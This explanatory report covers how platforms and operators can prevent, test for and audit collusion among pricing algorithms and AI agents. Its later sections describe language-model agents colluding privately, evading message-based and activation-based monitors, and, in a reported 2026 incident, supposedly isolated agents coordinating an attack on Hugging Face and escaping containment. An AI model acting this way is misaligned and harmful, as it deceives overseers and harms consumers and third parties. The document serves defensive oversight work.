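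But the simple rule also intensifies competition, which makes the punishment for undercutting more severe. If N falls from 0.2 to 0, the required weight is only 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47. Johnson and colleagues' 2020 working paper of the same title shows that when each buyer sees a single seller, the required weight for n sellers is 1 − 1/n. That is 0.5 for two sellers, compared with about 0.39 in the standard simulated market when buyers see both. Sellers that change prices often are usually far more patient than that, so the simple rule won't stop them from colluding.

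If the sellers keep colluding, the rule leaves buyers worse off. The cartel lowers its prices somewhat, because with fewer products on display, each takes fewer sales from the others, but the working paper shows that the lower prices never make up for the smaller choice. If the sellers are already competing, the rule pushes prices down to cost, and buyers gain as long as they see more than about 37 per cent of the sellers. An operator therefore needs some idea of whether sellers are colluding before it uses the simple rule.

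### Rewarding past price cuts

The second rule also depends on past prices. The cheapest seller gets the only place on display and keeps it in later periods, unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a fixed margin. This makes it hard for rivals to punish a seller for cutting its price.

Suppose each product in the standard market costs $1, 100 shoppers arrive each period, and the margin is 30 cents. Two colluding sellers would charge about $1.80 and each hold the place half the time, so each would earn $27.60 a period on average. If one of them undercuts slightly, it takes the place and earns about $55 that period. It can then keep the place by dropping its price to $1.30, because to take it a rival would have to charge less than $1 and lose money. The seller then earns about $28.30 a period. Undercutting therefore earns more than colluding both immediately and in every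 later period, so it is more profitable however patient the sellers are.

Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on pairs of Q-learning sellers, with 1,000 runs for each setting. They varied the share of shoppers who saw only one seller, while the rest saw both. The table shows changes relative to having no rule. Consumer surplus is what the purchases are worth to buyers minus what they pay, and it includes the value of having a choice.

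| Products | Rule | Price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite different | Simple | −7% | −7% |
| Quite different | Past prices | −18% | +25% |
| Close substitutes | Simple | −8% | +35% |
| Close substitutes | Past prices | −15% | +75% |

The figures for the second rule are its best results, which came when 96 and 99 per cent of shoppers saw only one seller. When all shoppers saw only one seller, most of the benefit disappeared. The researchers suggest that a seller that isn't shown then earns nothing over a wide range of prices, so a program that learns from its profits can't tell which price cuts would help. A very large margin caused similar problems, although in theory it should have worked just as well.

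The results also depended on how the programs learned. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, with 70 per cent of shoppers seeing one seller. With two sellers of quite different products, the simple rule raised consumer surplus in 13 per cent of the combinations and the second rule in 68 per cent. With three sellers, these figures were 0 and 98 per cent. With two sellers of close substitutes, both rules raised consumer surplus in about 80 per cent.

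A platform that adopts the second rule should probably tell sellers how it works. When the programs could track who held the place, the largest gain in consumer surplus for quite different products rose from 25 per cent to 50 per cent.

The protected place can also keep out better sellers. With a margin of 30 cents, a newcomer that could sell for 20 cents less than the current holder wouldn't get the place. In the 2023 supplement to the published article, Johnson and colleagues show that the platform can occasionally reopen the place to everyone, at random times, and still get prices down to cost, provided the holder usually keeps it and the margin is large enough. They also consider giving several sellers a protected place, but the guarantee then requires far more competitors. For the values used in the simulations when products are quite different, their proof covers two protected places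 only if nearly 6,000 sellers compete for them.

### Letting the platform learn a rule

A platform can also hide every seller whose price is above a threshold. This leaves buyers more choice than showing only one seller, because every seller that prices low enough appears. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) proves that a fixed threshold just above the sellers' cost would bring prices down almost to cost while still showing every seller.

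But a fixed threshold requires the platform to know the sellers' costs, and it fails when those costs change. If the threshold is $1.05 and costs rise from $1 to $1.10, sellers must either lose money or disappear from the page. Brero and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to find rules that set the threshold from current prices. In each training round, the platform's program tried a rule and gave simulated Q-learning sellers time to adapt, because a rule can look good until sellers learn how to respond to it. The program's reward was the consumer surplus that followed.

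The researchers report that the learned rules did better than the hand-designed ones from Johnson and colleagues' working paper and kept working when costs changed. The program could also learn them without seeing the sellers' internal estimates, which a real platform wouldn't have. Training on a live market could still be slow and expensive, because real sellers and shoppers would have to trade under the bad rules the program tries while learning.

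Neither team tested its rules on language-model sellers. The second rule could work for them, because the theory behind it doesn't depend on how sellers learn. But Q-learners had trouble when all shoppers saw one seller, which shows that programs don't always behave as theory predicts. An operator whose sellers use language models would need to run its own simulations before using either rule.

### Changing who competes and what they see

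A platform can influence how many sellers compete for the same buyers, for example by making it easier for sellers to join or by showing sellers from several regions together. Keppo and colleagues tested how the number of sellers and differences between them affected prices. Their language-model sellers were patient except where noted in the table.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
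|---|---|
| Two | 22% |
| Three | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |
| Two, one of them short-sighted | 10% |
| Two, one with less market data | 7% |
| One, against a Q-learner with a fixed strategy | 2% |
| One, against a Q-learner that was still learning | 8% |
| Two, with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 21% |

Going from two sellers to five nearly eliminated the markup, but going from two to three raised it. Part of that rise may be because a third seller increases the largest possible markup. In the standard market, that maximum grows from 31 to 46 per cent, because the competitive price falls from $1.47 to $1.37 and the joint-profit price rises from $1.93 to $2.00. If Keppo and colleagues' market works similarly, three sellers came only slightly closer to a full cartel than two did. Either way, an operator can't assume that adding one seller will reduce the markup.

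The drop at four and five sellers may have more to do with coordination than with incentives. Patient sellers can in theory sustain high prices in groups of five, but they need to settle on a price first. Three sellers took longer to do this than two, and five hadn't done it by the end of the experiment, though they might have with more time.

Unequal access to data about the rival's past prices cut the markup from 22 to 7 per cent, probably because a seller can't credibly threaten to punish a price cut it can't detect. Keppo and colleagues see this as support for the theory behind the RealPage case, in which landlords supplied private data to a shared program. But an operator could hardly give some sellers less data than others without treating them unfairly. It could more easily stop supplying rivals' prices to everyone, though the experiment didn't test this. Sellers can also usually find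 those prices by visiting the site as shoppers, so withholding them may only delay sellers.

Pairing a language model with a Q-learner kept prices close to the competitive level. The researchers think Q-learners can't interpret the language model's attempts to establish a high price. But the sellers competed for only 1,000 periods, while the Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market needed 850,000 on average to settle. In cases where the Q-learner was still learning, the result therefore shows only that the pair didn't collude within 1,000 periods.

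A difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Having every seller use a different version of the same vendor's model may therefore offer little protection against collusion. Operators generally can't tell sellers which software to use, but they can check whether most sellers in a small market rely on the same tool and, if so, watch prices there more closely.

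### Enforcing published rules

An operator can also penalise sellers when the market shows signs of collusion. *Institutional AI* tested this in the market described earlier, where pairs of language-model firms could raise profits by specialising in different goods. One group of firms had no special rules, and a second had a ban on collusion written into their prompts. A third had published rules stating the penalties for suspicious conduct and how a firm could return to good standing. In this third group, one program looked for evidence of collusion in the public market results, and another applied the penalties and kept a permanent log.

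Each condition had 90 runs, with three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Severe collusion occurred in 45 runs (50 per cent) without special rules and in 5 runs (5.6 per cent) with enforced rules. The written ban gave no reliable improvement. The effect of a ban may depend on the model, because Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to an instruction to avoid collusion.

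Penalties make high prices less profitable. In the earlier example, an expected penalty of 0.1 a period lowers the profit from the high price to 0.4. If a seller that undercuts avoids the penalty, the weight sellers must put on the future to sustain collusion rises to (0.7 − 0.4)/(0.7 − 0.2), or 0.6, the same as in the first example of steering. An operator that catches collusion a quarter of the time would need a penalty of 0.4 to make the expected penalty 0.1. Once the expected penalty reaches 0.3, colluding earns no more than competing.

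Large penalties are risky when the evidence is ambiguous. If the operator wrongly penalises honest sellers 5 per cent of the time, a penalty of 0.4 costs each of them an average of 0.02 a period, a tenth of their competitive profit. Firms that specialise for efficiency would be especially likely to be wrongly penalised.

The drop from 50 to 5.6 per cent may also overstate the benefit to customers. The enforcement program and the researchers' main measure of collusion both relied on market outcomes, such as how far each firm specialised. Firms could have learned to avoid the patterns that triggered penalties and kept prices up in other ways. The experiment is still the best evidence here that enforcement can succeed where a written ban fails, but an operator that adopts this kind of enforcement should also track what buyers pay.

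### How buyers' agents choose between offers

A price cut wins customers only if buyers notice it. When software agents shop for people, whether they notice it depends on which offers they see, how many and in what order. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) reports that shopping agents in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace study (2025) strongly preferred the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the list 77 per cent of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but an operator can easily test an agent for order bias by showing it the same offers in different orders.

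If buyers' agents mostly take the first offer, undercutting brings in few extra customers. Suppose undercutting earns 0.55 instead of 0.7, while the other profits stay the same. The weight sellers must place on future profits then falls from 0.4 to 0.05/0.35, or about 0.14, so even quite impatient sellers could keep prices high.

The number of offers each buyer's agent sees matters too, but less than how the platform picks them. With ten sellers and three offers per agent, a seller that cuts its price reaches only 30 per cent of buyers if the platform picks offers at random, but all of them if it picks the three cheapest. Showing more offers would also help the price-cutting seller, as long as the agent compares them all.

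An operator can reduce the advantage of speed by collecting offers until a deadline and then passing them on together. It can shuffle the offers so that no seller benefits from its position every time, or sort them by total price so that sellers gain from cutting prices when an agent prefers offers at the top of the list. Sorting by price alone could encourage sellers to lower quality, so it suits standard products best.

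### The design of repricing tools

Many small sellers set prices with repricing tools, which follow if-then rules such as "match the cheapest rival". *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote a pricing rule using a dashboard modelled on these tools. Each rule then competed against another participant's for 50 periods. Prices ran from 2 to 10, costs were zero, and the cheaper seller made the only sale in each period.

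The researchers added features common in commercial tools: warnings about price wars, advice from a language model and ready-made strategies. Most of these raised market prices. The average price was highest when the dashboard offered a tit-for-tat rule, which responds to the rival's price in kind. People mainly started at higher prices and chose more lenient rules. Prices didn't usually climb during a game, so the features seem to have had their effect before the rules began interacting.

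Matching a rival's price can remove the reason to cut prices, even though it sounds competitive. Suppose two sellers start at 10, and each keeps its price after a sale and matches its rival's after losing one. They share the sales and earn 5 a period on average. If one seller starts at 9 instead, it earns 9 a period until its rival matches, which takes one or two periods, and averages 4.5 after that. It gains at most 8 points before the match, then loses half a point in each of the roughly 48 remaining periods, or about 24 points in total.

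Hillenbrand and colleagues also let language models write the pricing rules on their own. Reasoning models reached substantially higher prices than people did, often through tit-for-tat, while models without reasoning more often undercut their competitors and ended up with low prices. Sellers that let a newer model make the whole decision may therefore raise prices without intending to collude.

A platform that provides its own repricing tool can drop the warnings about price wars and stop presenting price matching as the default. It has less control over outside tools. Their makers have a reason to keep these features because, as Hillenbrand and colleagues point out, sellers that make more profit are more likely to keep subscribing.

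### Whether the platform wants low prices

These rules work only if someone wants to use them, and a platform doesn't always earn more when prices fall. The table shows why, using the standard market with two sellers and 100 shoppers. The middle row uses the price that Johnson and colleagues' Q-learners reached without steering, and the last two columns show what the platform would earn from a 15 per cent commission or a fee of 20 cents per sale.

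| Price | Units sold | Sales revenue | 15% commission | 20-cent fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (competitive) | 94 | $139 | $20.80 | $18.90 |
| $1.68 (Q-learners) | 88 | $148 | $22.10 | $17.50 |
| $1.93 (joint profit) | 73 | $140 | $21.10 | $14.60 |

A platform that charges per sale earns most at the competitive price. One that takes a commission earns about 6 per cent less at the competitive price than at the Q-learners' price, but it wouldn't want a full cartel either, because its preferred price in this market is about $1.73. The table leaves out the effect of fees on the sellers' own prices. A seller that buys a product for $1 and pays a 15 per cent commission must charge about $1.18 to break even. In their supplement, Johnson and colleagues show that when such costs are high enough, even competitive prices can exceed the revenue-maximising level, and a commission-based platform then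 also gains from pushing prices down.

Lower prices may also attract more shoppers. The working paper calculates how many more a platform that earns commission would need to break even, with the rule based on past prices and 70 per cent of shoppers seeing one seller. Each 1 per cent rise in consumer surplus had to bring in about 0.3 per cent more shoppers when products were close substitutes, and 2 per cent more when they were quite different. A platform that competes for shoppers might achieve 0.3 per cent, but 2 per cent seems much harder, especially for a platform that most shoppers already use.

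A platform that benefits from high prices can also encourage them by recommending prices to its sellers. In simulations by Hickok (2024), recommendations that drew on the platform's private information about demand reduced average consumer surplus by 31 per cent when sellers used pricing algorithms.

Advertising gives the platform another reason to steer buyers badly, because it can earn more by selling the best positions than by giving them to the best offers. Affonso simulated a platform and six sellers that all learned by trial and error. The platform decided how much its ranking should depend on sellers' bids, and the sellers decided how much to bid and how much persuasive wording to use. The buyer was a formula that imitated known biases of AI shopping agents, such as the preference for products at the top of a list.

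Consumer surplus fell by 27 per cent when only the platform adapted. It rose by nearly 10 per cent when only the sellers adapted and the platform ranked by quality, because better sellers had higher margins and could spend more on promotion. When both adapted, it fell by 37 per cent, more than twice the 17 per cent that adding the two effects would give. The platform had put weaker products in the positions where persuasive wording worked best.

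Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion, but the platform and sellers each profited from the same weakness in the shopping agent without threatening or punishing each other. The steering rules that break up a cartel of sellers would be of little use here, because the platform that has to apply them also profits. Making shopping agents less sensitive to position would address the cause more directly. When the position bias was switched off, the sellers' persuasive wording no longer harmed consumers.

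The effect of the sellers' tactics also depended heavily on how much weight the platform's ranking gave to bids. In separate runs with a fixed ranking, the tactics helped consumers even when bids counted for two-thirds of the ranking, but reduced consumer surplus by 69 per cent when bids alone determined it. Affonso describes this as an on-off switch, but the simulation didn't test any weight between two-thirds and one, so the harm could begin gradually somewhere in that range. The exact figures also depend on the formula that stood in for the shopping agent, and no live model made a purchase.

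Sellers that learn to bid less against one another for advertising would have lower costs, and might pass some of the saving on to buyers. So advertising doesn't always raise prices, but a platform that sells it can still have different interests from its buyers, even when it takes no share of sales. Some scholars want dominant platforms to have a duty to design rules that promote competition. Johnson and colleagues mention this proposal but don't argue for it. The case for such a duty seems strongest where a platform earns from commissions or paid positions and shoppers have few other places to buy.

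## Testing a layout and keeping it in force

Market rules, networks and disclosure settings help only if agents respond to them as the designer expects. An assessor, who might work for the operator, a customer or a regulator, can test this in simulation before launch and check what the agents do once the system is running.

### Simulating the layout before launch

The assessor first writes down which agents may deal with, observe and message which others, then runs that layout with the models and prompts expected in actual use. Testing with a cheaper model is risky because, in most of the experiments with language models, changing the model affected cooperation more than changing the network did. Idowu and colleagues propose moving from simulation to a small, low-stakes pilot, and launching fully only after the system has resisted collusion in several test environments.

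To learn each network's effect, the assessor should change one at a time while keeping the other two fixed. This can miss effects that depend on changing more than one network. In the ring of five agents described earlier, C's extra observation link exposed a scheme that B and D had arranged by message, so testing that link without the message channel would have shown little benefit. The assessor should therefore also test the combinations the operator is seriously considering. Two versions of each network give eight possible combinations.

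The test population should include agents the designer does not want in the system. One set of runs can use copies of a single model, another can use a realistic mix of models, and a third can include a few agents instructed to exploit their partners, spread a false claim or fix prices.

Each run should also record effects on outsiders, such as the prices customers pay, because a layout that increases cooperation can still do more harm than good.

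### How many runs a test needs

Agents in the same run influence one another, so 200 decisions by ten agents are not 200 independent observations. The assessor should calculate one cooperation rate per run and compare the averages. For a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the standard approximation for the number of runs per layout is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)², or about 15.7 × (s/d)²,

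where d is the difference to detect and s is the standard deviation between runs. For a 10-point change in cooperation, this gives:

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per layout |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 16 |
| 20 points | 63 |
| 30 points | 142 |

The middle row is a reasonable starting assumption. In Ilami and Heydari's public-goods game on the two-group network, scores varied between runs by the equivalent of almost 20 points of contribution. An assessor who compares five new layouts with the current one should use a stricter significance level, such as 1 per cent for each comparison, which raises the number of runs needed from 63 to 94. When only two layouts are compared, starting both from the same conditions can reduce the number, and 32 pairs are enough if the paired results have a correlation of 0.5.

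### Auditing prices after launch

Sellers may behave differently once real money is involved, so the assessor also needs a test that works on ordinary trading records. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) improves an audit that Hartline and others proposed in 2024. The audit measures a seller's regret, the extra profit the seller could have earned by pricing differently while its rivals' prices stayed the same.

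The audit takes each price the seller charged and asks whether another price would have earned more in those rounds. It then adds up the best possible improvements:

regret = (1/T) Σ_p max_q Σ_t π_t(p) [(q − c) x_t(q) − (p − c) x_t(p)].

Here T is the number of rounds, c is the seller's cost, π_t(p) is the probability that its program charged p in round t, and x_t(q) is the demand the seller would have had at price q in that round.

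In the standard market used earlier, if both sellers charge the joint-profit price of $1.93, either one could earn about $7.60 more per period by cutting its own price to $1.66. That forgone profit is its regret. At the competitive price of $1.47, regret is zero.

The auditor needs the price in each round, the demand at that price, the program's probability of choosing each price, and a range for the seller's cost. It doesn't need the program's code or the rivals' prices. It estimates demand at other prices from the rounds in which the program charged them.

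The 2024 version required every program to occasionally charge every possible price. The 2025 version drops this requirement and puts the burden of proof on the seller by making unfavorable assumptions about prices it never tried. If a seller never tried $1.60, the auditor assumes that demand at that price would have been as high as at the nearest lower price it did try. A seller that always charged $1.47 would probably fail, because it has no records showing that customers would have bought less at a higher price. Language-model sellers pose a further problem because they give one price without the probabilities of others. An operator would have to estimate those probabilities by asking the agent for a price many times from the same history.

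Passing the audit shows that the seller priced close to its best response in that run, but it doesn't show that the seller's program never colludes. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that flips a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one. If the coin picks the competitive program, the seller passes. The auditor should also test every seller, because one that passes may have a rival that is manipulating it into charging more, and that rival would fail.

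The most serious gap is that high prices can look competitive if the seller might have high costs. In the standard market, a seller whose cost was about $1.54 instead of $1 would do best to match a rival's price of $1.93. An auditor that accepted costs up to $1.54 would therefore pass a full cartel. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with Q-learning sellers. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its true cost but pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible.

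The audit can also require a lot of data. Suppose there are ten possible prices up to $1, the seller uses each at least 5 per cent of the time, and the auditor tolerates a regret of one cent per round. By the paper's formula, the auditor then needs about 7 billion rounds for 95 per cent confidence. That figure covers the worst case, and fewer rounds may often be enough, but the method suits busy online markets much better than small ones.

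High regret doesn't prove collusion either, because a seller that prices badly also has high regret. Hartline and colleagues consider it acceptable to fail such a seller, since good pricing programs are easy to obtain. An operator still needs the paired deviation test to learn whether rivals punish price cuts.

### Auditing teams that share a goal

Agents can also collude inside a team by helping one another at the expense of the team's shared task. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated hospitals, software projects and meeting scheduling. The agents discussed a plan, then chose their actions. The researchers knew how much each combination of actions was worth, so they could calculate how far the team fell short of the best possible result.

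To see whether a subgroup benefited, the researchers calculated how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own action. If agents outside the subgroup could have gained more than those inside it, the subgroup had an advantage. Separately, GPT-5.4 read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude. Compared with runs without the channel, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but the collusion score rose by a point or more in only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, both measures rose in 15 of the 19.

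The first result could be due to chance. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more would go up about a third of the time, and 15 or more about 1 per cent of the time. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. An assessor could add a control in which the pair gets an extra channel that everyone can read.

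Comparing messages with actions is more useful. Some agents planned to collude but then chose harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage without sending suspicious messages. An assessor that reads only messages would therefore raise false alarms and miss some harm.

The damage also depended on the colluders' position. In the hospital simulation, one agent controlled shared supplies. When a subgroup with that agent in it had instructions to damage the team's result, the team's shortfall was between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 normally. Subgroups of ordinary departments caused shortfalls of 0.07 to 0.20. An assessor with limited time should start with agents that control something the others need.

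The researchers also tested two remedies, auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records. Both significantly reduced collusion.

These audits assume that the assessor already knows which agents might be colluding and what the team's best result would be. Most of the teams were also copies of a single model. Most experiments used only five random seeds, and the main one used ten, with two runs per seed. If results varied between runs by 20 points, five runs per condition would reliably detect only differences of about 35 points or more, and 20 runs would detect differences of about 18 or more.

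### Detecting collusion from internal states

If colluding agents leave no trace in their messages, an operator that runs the models itself can examine their activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones. It was trained on committees of four in which some members had agreed in private how to vote. The classifier scores each agent, and the researchers tried five ways of using these scores to judge the group, such as taking the highest score or comparing the top two with the rest.

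They then tested the detectors on a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and passed the count to another through innocent-looking conversation. The best method reached an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four open-weight models, where accuracy is the chance that a detector scores a random collusive run above a random honest one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples from the training data, caught 11 of 20 collusive runs.

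The detectors did much worse on six new kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. On these tasks, the best method on Llama 3.1 70B caught only 38 per cent of collusive runs when the researchers limited false alarms to 1 per cent. If 10 out of 10,000 runs on a platform involved collusion, such a detector would flag about four of them, along with about 100 honest runs. The best method also varied by model and task, so an operator couldn't know in advance which to use.

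The five methods were even less accurate when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one experiment, two agents had to check each other's work, but a software fault kept them from seeing enough of it. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one of them approved work anyway. The methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73 at identifying these rounds, and three did no better than guessing. Only two of the 229 rounds contained any written reasoning about colluding. Rose and colleagues don't know whether the agents were colluding or just judging poorly.

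This method could be a useful extra check for a company that runs open-weight models, but it isn't reliable enough to justify a penalty. Operators of most open platforms can't use it, because they can't see the activations of the commercial models that agents' owners use.

### When the real layout differs from the plan

All these tests can mislead if agents have contacts that the assessor doesn't know about. In a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. These findings come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Even the investigators' data lacked a small part of the communication.

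Unplanned links can invalidate calculations about the intended network. In the epidemic model described earlier, a false claim can't spread between isolated agents, however persuasive it is. If all 1,200 agents can read one another's messages and the correction rate is 0.3, the claim can at first spread faster than it is corrected, even if its chance of convincing each reader is only about one in 4,000.

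An operator should therefore record actual contacts and regularly compare them with the permitted ones. Idowu and colleagues recommend logging each message with its time and route, agents' actions, and everything agents read from or write to shared memory. The operator should keep this log where the agents can't change it. In a star, a single message sent directly between workers shows that the actual layout differs from the plan.

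Logs cover only the channels the operator knows about, so the operator can also look for the effects of unknown ones. One test is to give an agent a harmless random codeword and check whether it turns up in the work of agents that the codeword could not reach by any permitted route. Another is to interrupt a permitted link and check whether the agents it connects still coordinate. If they do, they may have another route, although two copies of the same model can also make matching choices without any contact.

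The simulations need the same checks. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their testing environments, so an assessor shouldn't assume that hostile agents will stay inside a test.

### Responding when a layout fails

The operator should decide before launch what will count as a warning and what it will do in response.

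| Sign | First check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows a contact that the layout doesn't permit | Who used it, and for what | Suspend the link and save the records |
| A codeword reaches an agent with no permitted route | Shared memory, tools and accounts | Pause the affected group until someone finds the route |
| Cooperation falls below its range in the pilot | Recent changes to models, prompts or links | Roll back to the last tested version |
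| Agents earn more while outsiders do worse | Prices, regret and responses to price cuts | Restrict the links or information that help agents coordinate |
| Several agents repeat the same false claim | Where the claim started | Suspend links from the source and correct later work |

The response should depend on how strong the evidence is. Idowu and colleagues suggest monitoring agents more closely after a weak signal, restricting their communication after a stronger one, and imposing sanctions only when confidence is high. They also recommend some random audits, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect a check.

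Suspending one link is usually less disruptive than stopping the whole system, but it won't help if the agents can still reach each other by another route. Rolling back the layout may not be enough either, because agents that agreed on a plan through an unplanned link may still have the plan in memory after the link is gone. The operator may need to restore an earlier copy of their memories or restart them.

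Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a weekly audit wrongly flags an honest team 5 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the team has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Rose and colleagues describe a way to limit this risk. The auditor keeps a score, starting at 1, and after each check multiplies it by a number that reflects the new evidence. That number must average no more than 1 when there is no collusion. If the auditor acts only when the score reaches 20, the chance of ever accusing an honest team is at most 5 per cent, however long the checks continue. The researchers haven't yet tested this method on a large scale.

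### Who should be able to intervene

On a closed system, the company that runs the agents can suspend links itself. This is harder on an open platform, because the operator can act fastest but may profit from the conduct it is supposed to stop. For example, a platform that earns commission can profit from high prices.

Idowu and colleagues argue for separating oversight from operation. For example, they say the team that improves agents' performance shouldn't set the thresholds for detecting collusion. They also recommend outside audits and a shutdown control operated by humans, but none of their proposals has been tested.

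A sensible division of authority would let the operator's safety staff suspend a link or an agent immediately, but only for a limited time. An independent reviewer with access to the full log would then decide whether to extend the suspension, and could also order a suspension if the operator failed to act. The agents' owners should be able to see the reason for a suspension and appeal it, because a rival might report them falsely and a wrongful suspension could drive away their customers.

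The operator can't wait for a full explanation before it suspends anything. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training caused an agent's misbehaviour and whether planned fixes would address it. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but says a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. On an open platform, some of the evidence would belong to agents' owners and the companies that supply their models. The operator should make access to that evidence a condition of joining, because it will have much less leverage after an incident.
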